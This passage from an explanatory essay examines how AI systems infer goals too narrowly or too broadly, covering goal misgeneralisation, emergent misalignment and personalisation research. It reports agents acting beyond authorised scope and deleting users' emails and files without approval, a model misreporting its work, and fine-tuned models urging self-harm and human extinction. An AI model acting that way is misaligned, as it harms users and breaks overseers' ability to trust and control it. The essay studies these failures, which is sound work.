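De Font-Reaulx also describes a man called Ben who takes a tin of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the system already has the information that Ben hates anchovies, it can infer that he probably made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without such prior information, behaviour can't show whether a person chose what they wanted or made a mistake.

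They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. For example, suppose a woman gets to the station every morning just after the 8.00 train has left, and catches the 8.20.

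| What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|
| To catch the 8.00 | Sensibly, but she always underestimates the journey |
| Exactly what she does, including missing the 8.00 | Perfectly |
| The opposite of everything she does | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | She would act this way whatever she wanted |

Most people would choose the explanation in the top row, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor doesn't favour it. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. The bottom three contain little else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the top one is probably longer, because it must also specify how strong each of her biases is. In support, they point to how complicated human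 biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational.

Favouring narrow goals doesn't help either. The narrowest possible goal is to do exactly what she does, since only her actual behaviour satisfies it. If she pursues it perfectly, her behaviour has a probability of 1, so no other explanation can have a higher likelihood. Under this explanation, she intended every mistake she made.

Most goal-inference programs avoid the extreme version by assuming that people make random mistakes, but this fails when somebody repeats the same mistake. Suppose a program assumes that people catch the train they want nine times in ten and otherwise catch the next one. If a woman takes the 8.20 five mornings in a row, the evidence favours her wanting the 8.20 over the train before it by 9^5, or about 59,000 to 1. If the program also assumes that one person in ten is so badly organised that they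 always miss the train they want and catch the next, the same five mornings favour the 8.20 by only about 5 to 1. The program can't learn this allowance from her trips alone, because they fit both explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. Their theorem shows that a system needs some account of how people go wrong, and that watching them for longer, even in every possible situation, is no substitute. It doesn't show that goal inference is hopeless. As they point out, people judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share many of these assumptions.

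### When the goal is too broad

People leave most of the limits on a task unsaid, and ordinary tasks rarely test them. Someone who asks an AI agent to repair a website wants it to use only the access it has been given. The goals "repair the site" and "repair the site with the access you have" lead to the same behaviour when that access is enough, but to different behaviour when it isn't.

OpenAI tested whether models go beyond their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in released products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as evidence that the newer model is better aligned, and also says it better understands what users intend. But the number of oversteps doesn't show whether a model misunderstood the limits or understood and ignored them.

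The improvement didn't carry over to the next model. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about its work (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) that it did worse than its predecessor on both. Ray adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that it went beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions.

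The model clearly did more than people wanted, but none of these reports shows that it had inferred the wrong goal. The problems with honesty suggest that misunderstanding may not be the whole explanation, since an agent that had only misread its task would have no obvious reason to misreport what it did.

Other incidents have causes that look even less like goal inference. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails without her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent seems to have lost her instruction to wait when it compressed a very large inbox to fit its working memory. That left it with a broader task than she had set, but because it forgot an instruction,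 not because it inferred her goal badly. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent also destroyed a year of lecture notes and blamed its own carelessness. An agent's account of why it did something is weak evidence, but deleting pages isn't a plausible reading of a request to renumber them.

SmarterArticles also describes an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, in which agents acted outside the authority that users had given them in 19.2% of test runs. That figure does not establish why they did so. Researchers could investigate the cause by asking each agent, before it starts, which actions the user has authorised. If it answers correctly and then oversteps, better goal inference would not have prevented the problem.

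### When neither goal contains the other

A wrong goal can also be too narrow in one respect and too broad in another. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

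The goal "reach the end" wrongly excludes runs that stop at a coin halfway along and wrongly counts runs that miss the coin as successes. In the training levels, though, the same runs satisfied both this goal and the intended one of getting the coin. Any successful run was therefore equally probable under either goal, so the size principle could not distinguish between them, however many runs the agent completed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every training setting. Such training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

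This agent was learning from rewards, not inferring a person's goal, but Langosco and colleagues point out that inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. An observer who watched an expert play only the training levels couldn't tell whether the expert wanted to get the coin or to reach the end of the level.

A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easily results can hide the mistake. Its agent trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the end. When the coin moved, the agent still got it in 59% of levels, but probably mostly by accident, since a baseline agent got it in 55.5% and the trained agent would run straight past a coin.

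If the evidence fits both goals equally well, something other than the evidence determines which one the agent learns. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to look for the colour more than the shape. In a third experiment, agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect keys they could never use. They had learned to treat a means as an end, like the system that infers that Miriam wants to be vaccinated.

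A few of the right examples helped much more than many similar ones. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the goal the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to look for the coin anywhere if it had appeared throughout the last 20% of the training levels. But in the maze, where the target was a piece of cheese near one corner, the agent kept relying on the cheese's location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

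Such examples can have little effect on ordinary training when they are very rare. If the coin is away from the end in one level in a thousand, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most a thousandth of the available reward, so training barely corrects it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the agent to minimise its worst shortfall on any level instead of maximising its average reward. An ideal version of this method provably avoids the problem. Existing versions reduce it but don't always prevent it.

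### Too much correction and too little

More correction would have helped the CoinRun agent, but the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that correction has its own dangers. He is writing about a kind of AI, not yet built, that would learn roughly as he thinks the human brain does. It would have a fixed reward function and a learning process that keeps adjusting its desires to match the rewards it receives. Byrnes calls this adjustment sculpting.

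With too little sculpting, the AI may keep a misgeneralised goal like "reach the end". Even a good goal can cause trouble if it relies on a vague concept such as human flourishing, because new situations may fit only part of the concept. Byrnes gives the example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. A person can consult their own moral feelings about such a case, but an AI without similar feelings might extend the concept in ways people find appalling.

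If training shapes an AI's desires too much, they come to match the reward function's flaws as well. For example, a function that rewards human approval will also reward threatening people until they approve.

One of Byrnes's examples shows how too much and too little sculpting can relate to broad and narrow goals, though the two distinctions don't match neatly. He doubts that "don't be misleading" is any simpler to learn than "don't get caught being misleading", and expects the AI to learn the latter first. The latter is the broader goal, because everything that satisfies the honest goal also satisfies it. If the AI saw only honest answers, the size principle would favour honesty. But the AI also earns the reward when it misleads someone without getting caught, and that successful example fits only the broader goal. More training of this kind therefore makes the error worse.

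Byrnes suggests allowing some changes to the AI's desires and blocking others. He thinks human compassion works somewhat like this, in that people learn it from those around them and mostly don't unlearn it when nobody is suffering in front of them. He doesn't claim to have a plan for building an AI that works this way.

One commenter on the essay argued that current models already apply human moral judgement well to unfamiliar situations, and guessed that Claude 4 Opus would agree with Byrnes's considered views more closely than most people would. Another argued that much of morality comes from culture rather than innate instincts, and that models can learn culture from text. Byrnes replied that today's language models are "basically fine", mainly because they imitate human writing, but that he expects reinforcement learning to influence later systems more.

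The objections are good evidence that an AI can learn to make sensible moral judgements, but weaker evidence about what it will do, since it might judge correctly that an action exceeds its authority and take it anyway. A third commenter noted that an AI could have both problems at once, so a middle amount of sculpting wouldn't be enough. That seems right, because an AI can exploit a flaw in one part of its reward function while training has barely affected its desires about something else.

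### What more examples can repair

Suppose a system sees only positive examples, meaning things that satisfy the person. If its inferred goal is too narrow, some things that satisfy the person fall outside it, and seeing one of them refutes the goal. If the goal is too broad but includes everything that satisfies the person, no positive example can refute it.

In the shop, a customer who would be happy with any fruit picks something other than an apple three times in four. If she chooses freely five times, there is only a 1 in 1,024 chance that she picks an apple every time and leaves the mistaken belief that she wants only apples uncorrected. More observations don't help if the choices aren't free. Another two weeks of driving past the same repairs would only strengthen the mistaken inference made by the commuter's car.

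Suppose instead that she wants only apples and the system infers that any fruit will do. Under strong sampling, the size principle can still correct the system by making "fruit" less likely, though it never rules it out. The correction is slow when the inferred goal is only slightly too broad. If the customer will eat any of the 20 kinds of fruit except kiwis, each purchase favours the right goal over "fruit" by 20 to 19. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take 45 purchases, compared with two for "apples". If she avoids kiwis because of a severe allergy, the system's small error allows the most harmful outcome. The size principle does not reflect that harm, because it depends only on how many outcomes a goal includes.

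The system would correct its mistake as soon as the customer refused a kiwi. A system that acts on its beliefs is more likely to get such negative examples when its inferred goal is too broad, because people tend to object when it does something they don't want. It gets less feedback when the goal is too narrow, because a customer who likes all fruit takes the apple she is offered and has no reason to complain. But an objection can come too late to prevent harm. Yue told her agent to stop as soon as she saw what it was doing, but it kept deleting her email until she reached her computer.

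## Do language models favour narrow or broad readings of examples?

The agents that went beyond their instructions run on language models, and nobody gave those models an explicit rule for how broadly to read an example. People can put a few examples in a model's prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged, or they can fine-tune the model, which changes its parameters by training it further on many examples. Some models barely generalised from a single example in a prompt, while fine-tuning on one narrow fault has made many models misbehave far more widely.

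### The number game with a language model

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's o1-mini on Tenenbaum's number game. For each of 255 sets of one to four example numbers, they asked the model ten times whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged to the same concept. They compared its answers with those of at least nine people per question and with those of a Bayesian model. The Bayesian model's hypotheses include both rules, such as "multiples of 5", and intervals, such as "20 to 30". It applies the size principle and averages over hypotheses.

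With a single example, such as 10, o1-mini accepted little beyond the number itself. People also accepted some nearby numbers and some that shared a rule with it, as the Bayesian model predicts. The gap shrank with more examples, and with four examples o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

Bazigaran and Sohn then changed parts of the Bayesian model to see which mattered. The table shows how far each version's predictions were from the answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

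| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, best-fitting settings | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Picks the most probable concept instead of averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Picks the concept with the highest likelihood, ignoring the prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version in the last row fitted o1-mini best, though a distance of 0.42 is still a poor fit. This version amounts to the MIN rule, because the likelihood is highest for the smallest set that contains the examples. The model's intervals include single numbers, so the smallest set containing 10 is 10 alone. If o1-mini follows this rule, it starts out much narrower than people and broadens as it sees more examples, the opposite of an averaging learner.

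The answer format may also have made o1-mini look narrower than it was. If nine people each think there is a one-in-three chance that 20 belongs with 10, and three of them say yes, their average answer reflects that uncertainty. A model with the same belief that always gives the likelier answer will say no all ten times. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no would help to separate a narrow belief from a habit of always giving the likelier answer. The human results are ambiguous too. The averaging models fitted people far better than those that pick one concept, but a group average could look like this even if each person had settled on a single concept.

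The result for people counts slightly against the size principle, because removing it from the model improved the fit from 0.36 to 0.33. The full model reached 0.30 only after Bazigaran and Sohn tuned how strongly it favours rules over intervals and how often it expects people to answer at random. They didn't tune the version without the size principle, so the fair comparison is between the untuned models, at 0.36 with the principle and 0.33 without it.

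People may still take the size of a concept into account. The standard settings gave rules and intervals equal weight, but the best fit to people's answers put 90% of the weight on rules, so the size principle might do better with a more suitable prior. Still, the number game isn't evidence that people apply the principle at full strength. This is consistent with the word-learning experiments, where people narrowed their readings, but less than the formula predicts.

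o1-mini dates from 2024, and other models of that period behaved differently. DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to go beyond the examples, while Llama-3-8B sometimes accepted nearly every number and sometimes none. The results are therefore a poor guide to the much stronger systems of late 2026.

### Word lists and coin flips

A language model could narrow a concept without comparing hypotheses. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave small models lists of four words from one category, such as birds or sports. The models then assigned more probability to other members of the category. To explain this, the researchers looked at how the list changed the model's internal representation of the list's last word.

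A simple calculation predicted much of the change. It averages the representations of the four words, then applies one fixed transformation that strengthens the features that usually matter when words have something in common. A method that could adapt to each list did no better. The models therefore seem to strengthen mostly the features that matter in general, rather than features selected for each list.

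This resembles Caplan's account of word learning, in which shared features gain weight and learners don't compare the sizes of hypotheses. It also has no obvious counterpart to the size principle's exponent, since the average of four Dalmatians is about the same as one Dalmatian. But the main analyses always used four examples, so they can't show whether more examples would narrow the concept.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of evidence in *BayesBench* by showing seven models up to 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and asking each model to predict the next flip. If every bias is equally plausible at the start, the ideal estimate of the chance of heads after 15 heads in 20 flips is 16/22, or about 73%. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 50%, while larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 100%.

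An assistant that overreacted like this would become too sure of a narrow goal after a few matching choices. However, the researchers measured the probability that each model gave to answering "heads", so a model that favours the likelier answer would look overconfident even if its estimate of the coin's bias were sound. The models were also fairly old and had between 3 and 70 billion parameters.

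### A narrow fault with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to requests unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. This is called emergent misalignment. Other researchers have since produced it with incorrect advice on many subjects, with reinforcement learning, and with data that looks harmless.

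Here "narrow" and "broad" describe the range of situations in which the model misbehaves. The training data can be read narrowly, as "write insecure code, but behave well otherwise", or broadly, as "do harm whenever you can". The size principle might seem to favour the narrow reading, because if the trainer wanted every kind of harm, it would be a suspicious coincidence for the data to contain thousands of examples of bad code and none of bad medical advice.

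But fine-tuning often makes no use of that coincidence. Domingues and colleagues, for instance, trained their models to reproduce the answers and not the requests. Such training pushes a model towards the bad answer to each request in the data, and the requests that the trainer left out have no effect. This is weak sampling with respect to the choice of subject. Both readings can fit the answers equally well, just as "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the CoinRun agent's training levels equally well, so something other than the size principle has to determine which one the model learns.

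The effect varies greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with downloadable weights on each of 13 datasets, then tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. Their score is the increase in misbehaviour as a share of the largest increase possible:

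score = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A model that deceived people in 50% of cases before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards would score 0.5 for deception. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079. Larger models were not clearly more or less susceptible than smaller ones. For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained models on good answers to the same requests. These models scored close to zero, so most of the change came from the content of the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning in general.

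The results at both extremes need some caution. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left an important part of most of its layers untouched, so its near-zero score may not mean it would resist other kinds of training.

On the eight questions that researchers have used since the original study, models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average rate of misaligned answers that rounded to zero at two decimal places. They still showed more discrimination on the longer test, with a score of 0.18. Training on a narrow fault can therefore affect some behaviours and not others, and a short test can miss the affected ones.

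### Why the broad solution might be easier to learn

One possible explanation is that a narrow solution exists but ordinary training rarely finds it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They were looking for a version that learned the bad advice at least as well as the others but behaved better elsewhere. The differences between versions were small, and shrank as they tested the models on more questions. Across most of their models and datasets, misalignment rose as the models fitted the training data better.

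Changing the step size is only one way to look for a narrow solution, so this doesn't rule one out. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and others that compared narrow and general solutions directly. It found the general solution much easier to reach, judged by efficiency and stability.

Researchers still disagree about why. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a bad character the model had already learned to imitate. Others think the model picks up on the intent the data implies, since somebody who keeps writing insecure code for unsuspecting users probably means harm. A third group points to the training process. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation rests on different models and data, which makes them hard to test against one another.

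A mathematical argument shows how training could favour a simple solution even over one that fits the data better. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply a theory of Bayesian learning in neural networks to two solutions, one simple but misaligned and the other complex but aligned. Suppose the simple solution's loss, or average error, is higher by a per example, and the accurate solution is more complex by b. Leaving out smaller terms, after n examples:

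log of the odds for the simple solution = b × log n − a × n

The first term rewards simplicity and grows slowly with the amount of data, while the second penalises errors and grows in proportion to it. The accurate solution is therefore favoured eventually, but the simple one can be strongly favoured before then. If a is 0.01 and b is 5, the simple solution is favoured until about 4,200 examples.

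When both solutions fit equally well, as the two readings of the insecure code may, a is zero, the penalty disappears, and the formula gives odds of n^b for the simple solution. If b is 0.5, the odds are 10 to 1 after 100 examples and 100 to 1 after 10,000. More examples of the same fault would raise the odds of the general solution if it is the simpler one. Examples of good behaviour on other subjects would lower them, because the general solution would fit those examples badly. However, Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some real interventions hid the problem, leaving models that passed standard tests but still misbehaved in certain contexts.

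This preference is different from the size principle, although both come from Bayes' rule. The size principle favours a goal that few outcomes satisfy. The theory behind this formula favours a solution that many settings of the network's parameters can produce, because it takes up more of the space the learner is searching. A rule like "always do harm" could be broad, in that many outcomes satisfy it, and also easy to learn, in that many parameter settings produce it.

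The theory describes ideal Bayesian learning, and ordinary training works differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to an experiment in which small networks first approached a simpler, general solution and later memorised their training data, much as the theory predicts. But simplicity is hard to measure. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) constructs memorising and generalising solutions that are equally "flat" by its measure, meaning that small changes to the parameters do equally little harm to both. The overall size of the parameters does distinguish them. To apply the argument to emergent misalignment, researchers would need to measure the complexity of both solutions in the same model.

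### Letting a planner judge the proposals

Engineers can use a language model to suggest goals and another program to weigh the evidence, rather than relying on the model's own sense of how far to generalise. In Rational Inverse Reasoning, a method by Zandonati and colleagues, a language model proposes programs that describe the task, then revises them using a planner's scores.

The researchers tested their method on 35 simulated tabletop tasks, such as moving the smallest object to the centre. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, given the same instructions. Their method used the same model to make its first suggestions, so any improvement had to come from the scoring and revision. On the 25 easier tasks, the method had a 59% success rate in new scenes after three demonstrations, compared with 22% for Gemini alone. On the ten harder tasks, it identified the right task more than three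 and a half times as often as Gemini alone.

An informal survey compared the method with 23 people who had seen one demonstration. With three demonstrations, the method did better than people. With only one, its best guess was right less often than theirs, but its five best guesses included the right task about as often as people named it. This is a practical reason to keep several hypotheses instead of acting on the top one.

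Some of the inferred tasks were too narrow. For example, the method might infer that an object had to go in the top-right corner when either top corner would do. The robot still succeeded, because anything that satisfied the narrow goal also satisfied the real one. Success rates were therefore higher than the rates at which the method identified the task correctly, and a test that counted only successes would have missed the error. The error would matter if something blocked the top-right corner.

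The prompt asks the language model for short, general programs, which encourages broad readings, but the planner's scores can favour specific programs. Engineers also have to describe the environment to the planner in detail, and the tests used two-dimensional scenes where everything was visible, so the results may not carry over to a real kitchen.

A similar division of work helps when the evidence is a series of choices. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model estimates what a user is likely to prefer before the user has chosen anything, and a Bayesian calculation then updates the estimate using the user's choices. Putting the same choices in the language model's prompt instead was up to 17 percentage points less accurate on several datasets, and never significantly more accurate. The language model's initial estimate mattered less as choices came in. On three datasets, a learner with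 an uninformed prior caught up in accuracy after one choice.

Training can also teach a language model to do more of the updating itself. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a task in which a user chooses one of three flights in each of five rounds. The assistant has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and stops. The five choices have only 243 possible outcomes, but the user could have any of up to 625 combinations of preferences, so even a perfect assistant will often remain uncertain.

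Before fine-tuning, Gemma-2 9B agreed with the ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendation about a third of the time, no better than random guessing. Agreement rose to 69% after fine-tuning on the flights that users chose, and to 84% after fine-tuning instead on the ideal assistant's guesses, including its wrong ones. A likely reason is that the user's choice often depends on preferences they haven't yet revealed, whereas the ideal guess depends only on the evidence so far. When the model trained on these guesses was wrong, it also leaned more towards the ideal assistant's second choice. These were small, older models on one artificial task, but the result suggests that a model can learn better updating from examples of well-judged guesses than from the right answers alone.

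### Too narrow and too broad with the same user

Personal assistants have to decide how far a user's preference extends, and recent models sometimes extend it too far and sometimes not far enough. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would extend a preference to a new subject. They created 100 imaginary users, each with ten preferences that came up in conversation and three that an assistant would have to infer. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may also want natural cleaning supplies.

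All the models tested, including GPT-5, did worse on inferred preferences than on those users had expressed. Reminding the models to consider the user's preferences helped. With the reminder, several did better on inferred preferences than they had on expressed ones without it, so part of the problem was that they hadn't used what was already in the conversation. GPT-5 also improved, but it still scored lower on inferred preferences than on expressed ones.

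Some of this apparent narrowness may be reasonable. The users were imaginary, and a language model wrote both their stated preferences and the further ones that supposedly followed. A real person who buys cruelty-free shampoo may still want the strongest bleach available. Without asking real users, it is hard to tell whether a model failed to infer a real preference or the test included one that real users would not hold.

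Personalisation can also hide things that a user would have liked, and the user may never find out. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this preference narrowing. Across all the models tested, answers that drew on a user's profile or past conversations left out more of the useful options than answers that didn't.

The opposite mistake is to apply a preference where it doesn't belong, as when an assistant that has stored a user's liking for jokes puts one in a letter of condolence. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, gave models a request and a list of stored preferences, some of which didn't suit the request. The models did well when asked only which preferences applied. On one set of tests, Gemma-4-31B rejected 99% of the unsuitable preferences. But when it wrote the answers, they strongly reflected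 those same preferences, with an average score of 9.44 out of 10.

The researchers then asked the models to label each preference before answering. This reduced the problem, but the labels often got worse. Ministral-3-8B had correctly rejected 84% of the unsuitable preferences when labelling was its only task, but just 19% when it also had to write an answer. Models that reasoned at length before answering made the same kind of mistake.

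To find the cause, Jang and colleagues compared the probabilities that the models gave to "apply" and "suppress". Instructing the models to write an answer shifted the scores towards "apply" for both suitable and unsuitable preferences, but the models still separated the two groups about as well as before. The researchers could therefore reduce the mistakes by subtracting one fixed number from every score, with little loss of the preferences that users did want. This correction made the models less likely to act on a preference without changing their internal representation of whether it applied.

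## Should a system believe the narrow goal, or only act cautiously?

Jang and colleagues made language models less likely to act on a stored preference by subtracting a fixed number from their scores, without changing how well the models could tell which preferences applied. Anyone building a system that infers goals faces a similar choice between making it believe that people want narrow things and letting it believe whatever the evidence supports but making it act cautiously.

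### The case for believing the narrow goal

If people choose freely from everything that would satisfy them, a preference for narrow goals makes a system more accurate. Given the starting odds in the shop, about 86 in 100 customers who have taken three apples in a row want only apples. A system that ignores the size of each goal would estimate 9 in 100.

Another argument comes from language learning. Children hear plenty of correct sentences, but few people tell them which sentences are incorrect. If a child guesses a grammar that allows every correct sentence and some incorrect ones, no correct sentence will contradict it. This is the subset problem, and a system that infers too broad a goal from positive examples has the same difficulty. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that children nevertheless learn their own language and not a larger one that contains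 it.

E. Mark Gold formalised the problem in 1967. In his model, as Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) describe it in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, a learner sees an endless series of examples and, after each one, guesses the set they come from. It succeeds if it eventually reaches the right set and never changes its guess again.

Gold proved that some collections of sets are impossible to learn this way. For example, a collector might want either the first n stamps of an endless series, for some number n, or all of them. A learner that can identify every limited goal will fail to identify the unlimited one. If it keeps seeing only stamp 1, it must eventually guess "only the first". If stamp 2 is then added, it must eventually guess "the first two", and so on. A collector of the whole series could have produced these examples, but the learner never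 stops changing its guess. With negative examples, the learner can guess "all of them" until the collector refuses a stamp. Once the collector has accepted stamp n and refused stamp n + 1, the learner can identify the goal as the first n.

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed which collections of sets are learnable from positive examples alone. Each set needs a "tell-tale", a finite group of its members that no narrower set in the collection fully contains. In the shop, a pear is a tell-tale for "fruit" if the only other candidate is "apples". A learner can guess "apples" until a pear appears, then switch to "fruit". The endless series of stamps has no tell-tale, because any finite group of stamps also fits a limited goal.

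This supports guessing narrowly, but it doesn't show that the narrow goal is more probable. Gold's learner doesn't use probabilities, and its examples can arrive in any order, including one chosen to mislead it. It guesses "apples" first only because seeing a pear could correct that guess. An assistant could follow the same policy while thinking "fruit" far more likely. The size principle avoids the subset problem differently, by assuming that the examples are drawn at random from the true set, which Gold didn't assume. Programs that must never guess too broadly can also learn fewer collections of sets than programs without that restriction.

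### Acceptable actions without a known goal

An assistant mainly needs to do things that the person will accept, which can be easier than working out exactly what the person wants. In 2024 Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied a version of Gold's model in which the learner has to produce new members of the set rather than name it, and may make a finite number of mistakes first. They proved that this is possible for any list of infinite candidate sets, including lists for which Gold's task is impossible.

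The method draws its outputs from narrower and narrower sets. If the set it draws from lies inside the true set, everything it produces is acceptable, whether or not it has identified the true set. But it can cover very little of what would have been acceptable.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows that a learner can cover the whole true set only where it could also have identified that set. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) likewise concludes that the trade-off between validity and breadth is inherent in the problem.

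*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) measures how much breadth a learner has to give up. If someone ranks the members of the target set, one learner can always cover half of them. No learner can guarantee more, because whoever supplies the examples can use up the other half first. But the covered half may leave large gaps. For example, an assistant might offer plenty of fruit but never a pear. Under a stricter measure that counts such gaps, the guarantee falls to zero for some collections of sets. When items vary along two or more dimensions, covering one possible goal well can mean covering another badly, so the designer has to decide which goals matter most.

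These proofs show that a system can act safely without a correct belief about the goal, but they guarantee only that the mistakes will eventually stop. They set no limit on how many mistakes happen first or how much harm each one does.

### The case against

The size principle produces false confidence when the examples aren't chosen freely from the behaviours that satisfy the goal. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) ran simulations with the same doubling rule as the earlier table-laying program. When the program learned from demonstrations alone, it often became confident of the wrong rule for the task. They suggest that several identical demonstrations led it to favour a rule with too many requirements.

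False confidence in the narrow goal does more harm than a cautious action would, because a system uses the same belief for many decisions. Suppose the shop assistant can sign the customer up for a year's supply of apples, worth 40 points to her if she wants only apples and −30 if she would rather have a variety of fruit. After three apples, the expected value of signing her up is about 30 points under the size principle, but about −24 if the apples were uninformative. The same belief that would make the assistant cautious about buying a pear would also lead it to sign her up recklessly.

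### Apples and bananas

A simpler purchase separates the effect of belief from the effect of the stakes. After the same three apples, the assistant must choose between an apple and a banana. The apple is worth 10 points to the customer whichever goal she has. The banana is worth 15 if she wants any fruit and −20 if she wants only apples. For each fruit, the assistant multiplies each value by its probability and adds the results.

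| How the assistant reasons | Probability of "fruit" | Value of banana if a mistake costs 20 | Value of banana if a mistake costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the size principle | 0.14 | −15.3 | −41.2 |
| Without it | 0.91 | 11.8 | 9.1 |

He buys the apple if he uses the size principle. If he doesn't, he buys the banana, because its expected value is 11.8 and the apple's is 10. Raising the penalty for a mistake from 20 to 50 lowers the banana's expected value to 9.1, so he buys the apple again, although he still thinks "fruit" is 91% likely. His choice changes at a penalty of 40. He can therefore be cautious about serious mistakes without believing that the customer is fussy.

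He may not know whether she chose the apples freely. If he wrongly treats them as informative, he buys an apple and loses 1.8 points on average. If he wrongly treats them as uninformative, he buys a banana and loses about 25. If he averages over both possibilities, the banana is the better choice only if he is at least 93% sure that the apples were uninformative. With these stakes he will nearly always buy the apple, but he can do so while remaining unsure what she wants.

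Where possible, a system should keep its belief about the customer's goal separate from its caution in acting. The right amount of caution depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which changes from one decision to the next, while the evidence about the goal stays the same.

### Is narrow the same as safe?

A narrow belief isn't always safe, because a narrow reading of a prohibition permits more than a broad one, as with the moral rules that people learned from violations. Suppose a customer has returned three products, all containing walnuts. The shop sells 12 products with nuts, 4 of them with walnuts. If her returns are a random sample of what she objects to, the size principle favours "no walnuts" over "no nuts" by 3^3, or 27 to 1. An assistant that starts with even odds and acts on the more probable rule would treat an almond cake as acceptable to buy for her.

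Weighing the stakes protects her here too. Suppose the almond cake is worth 12 points if she avoids only walnuts and −500 if she is allergic to all nuts, while a plain cake is worth 10. There is still a 3.6% chance that the rule covers all nuts, so the almond cake's expected value is about −6. The assistant buys the plain cake even though he thinks the almond one would probably be fine.

To get this caution from beliefs alone, a designer would have to make the system favour narrow goals when people show what they want and broad rules when they show what they forbid. But the size principle favours the smaller set in both cases. Reversing it for prohibitions might be prudent, but the system would no longer be inferring the rule from the evidence.

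### Conservative concepts

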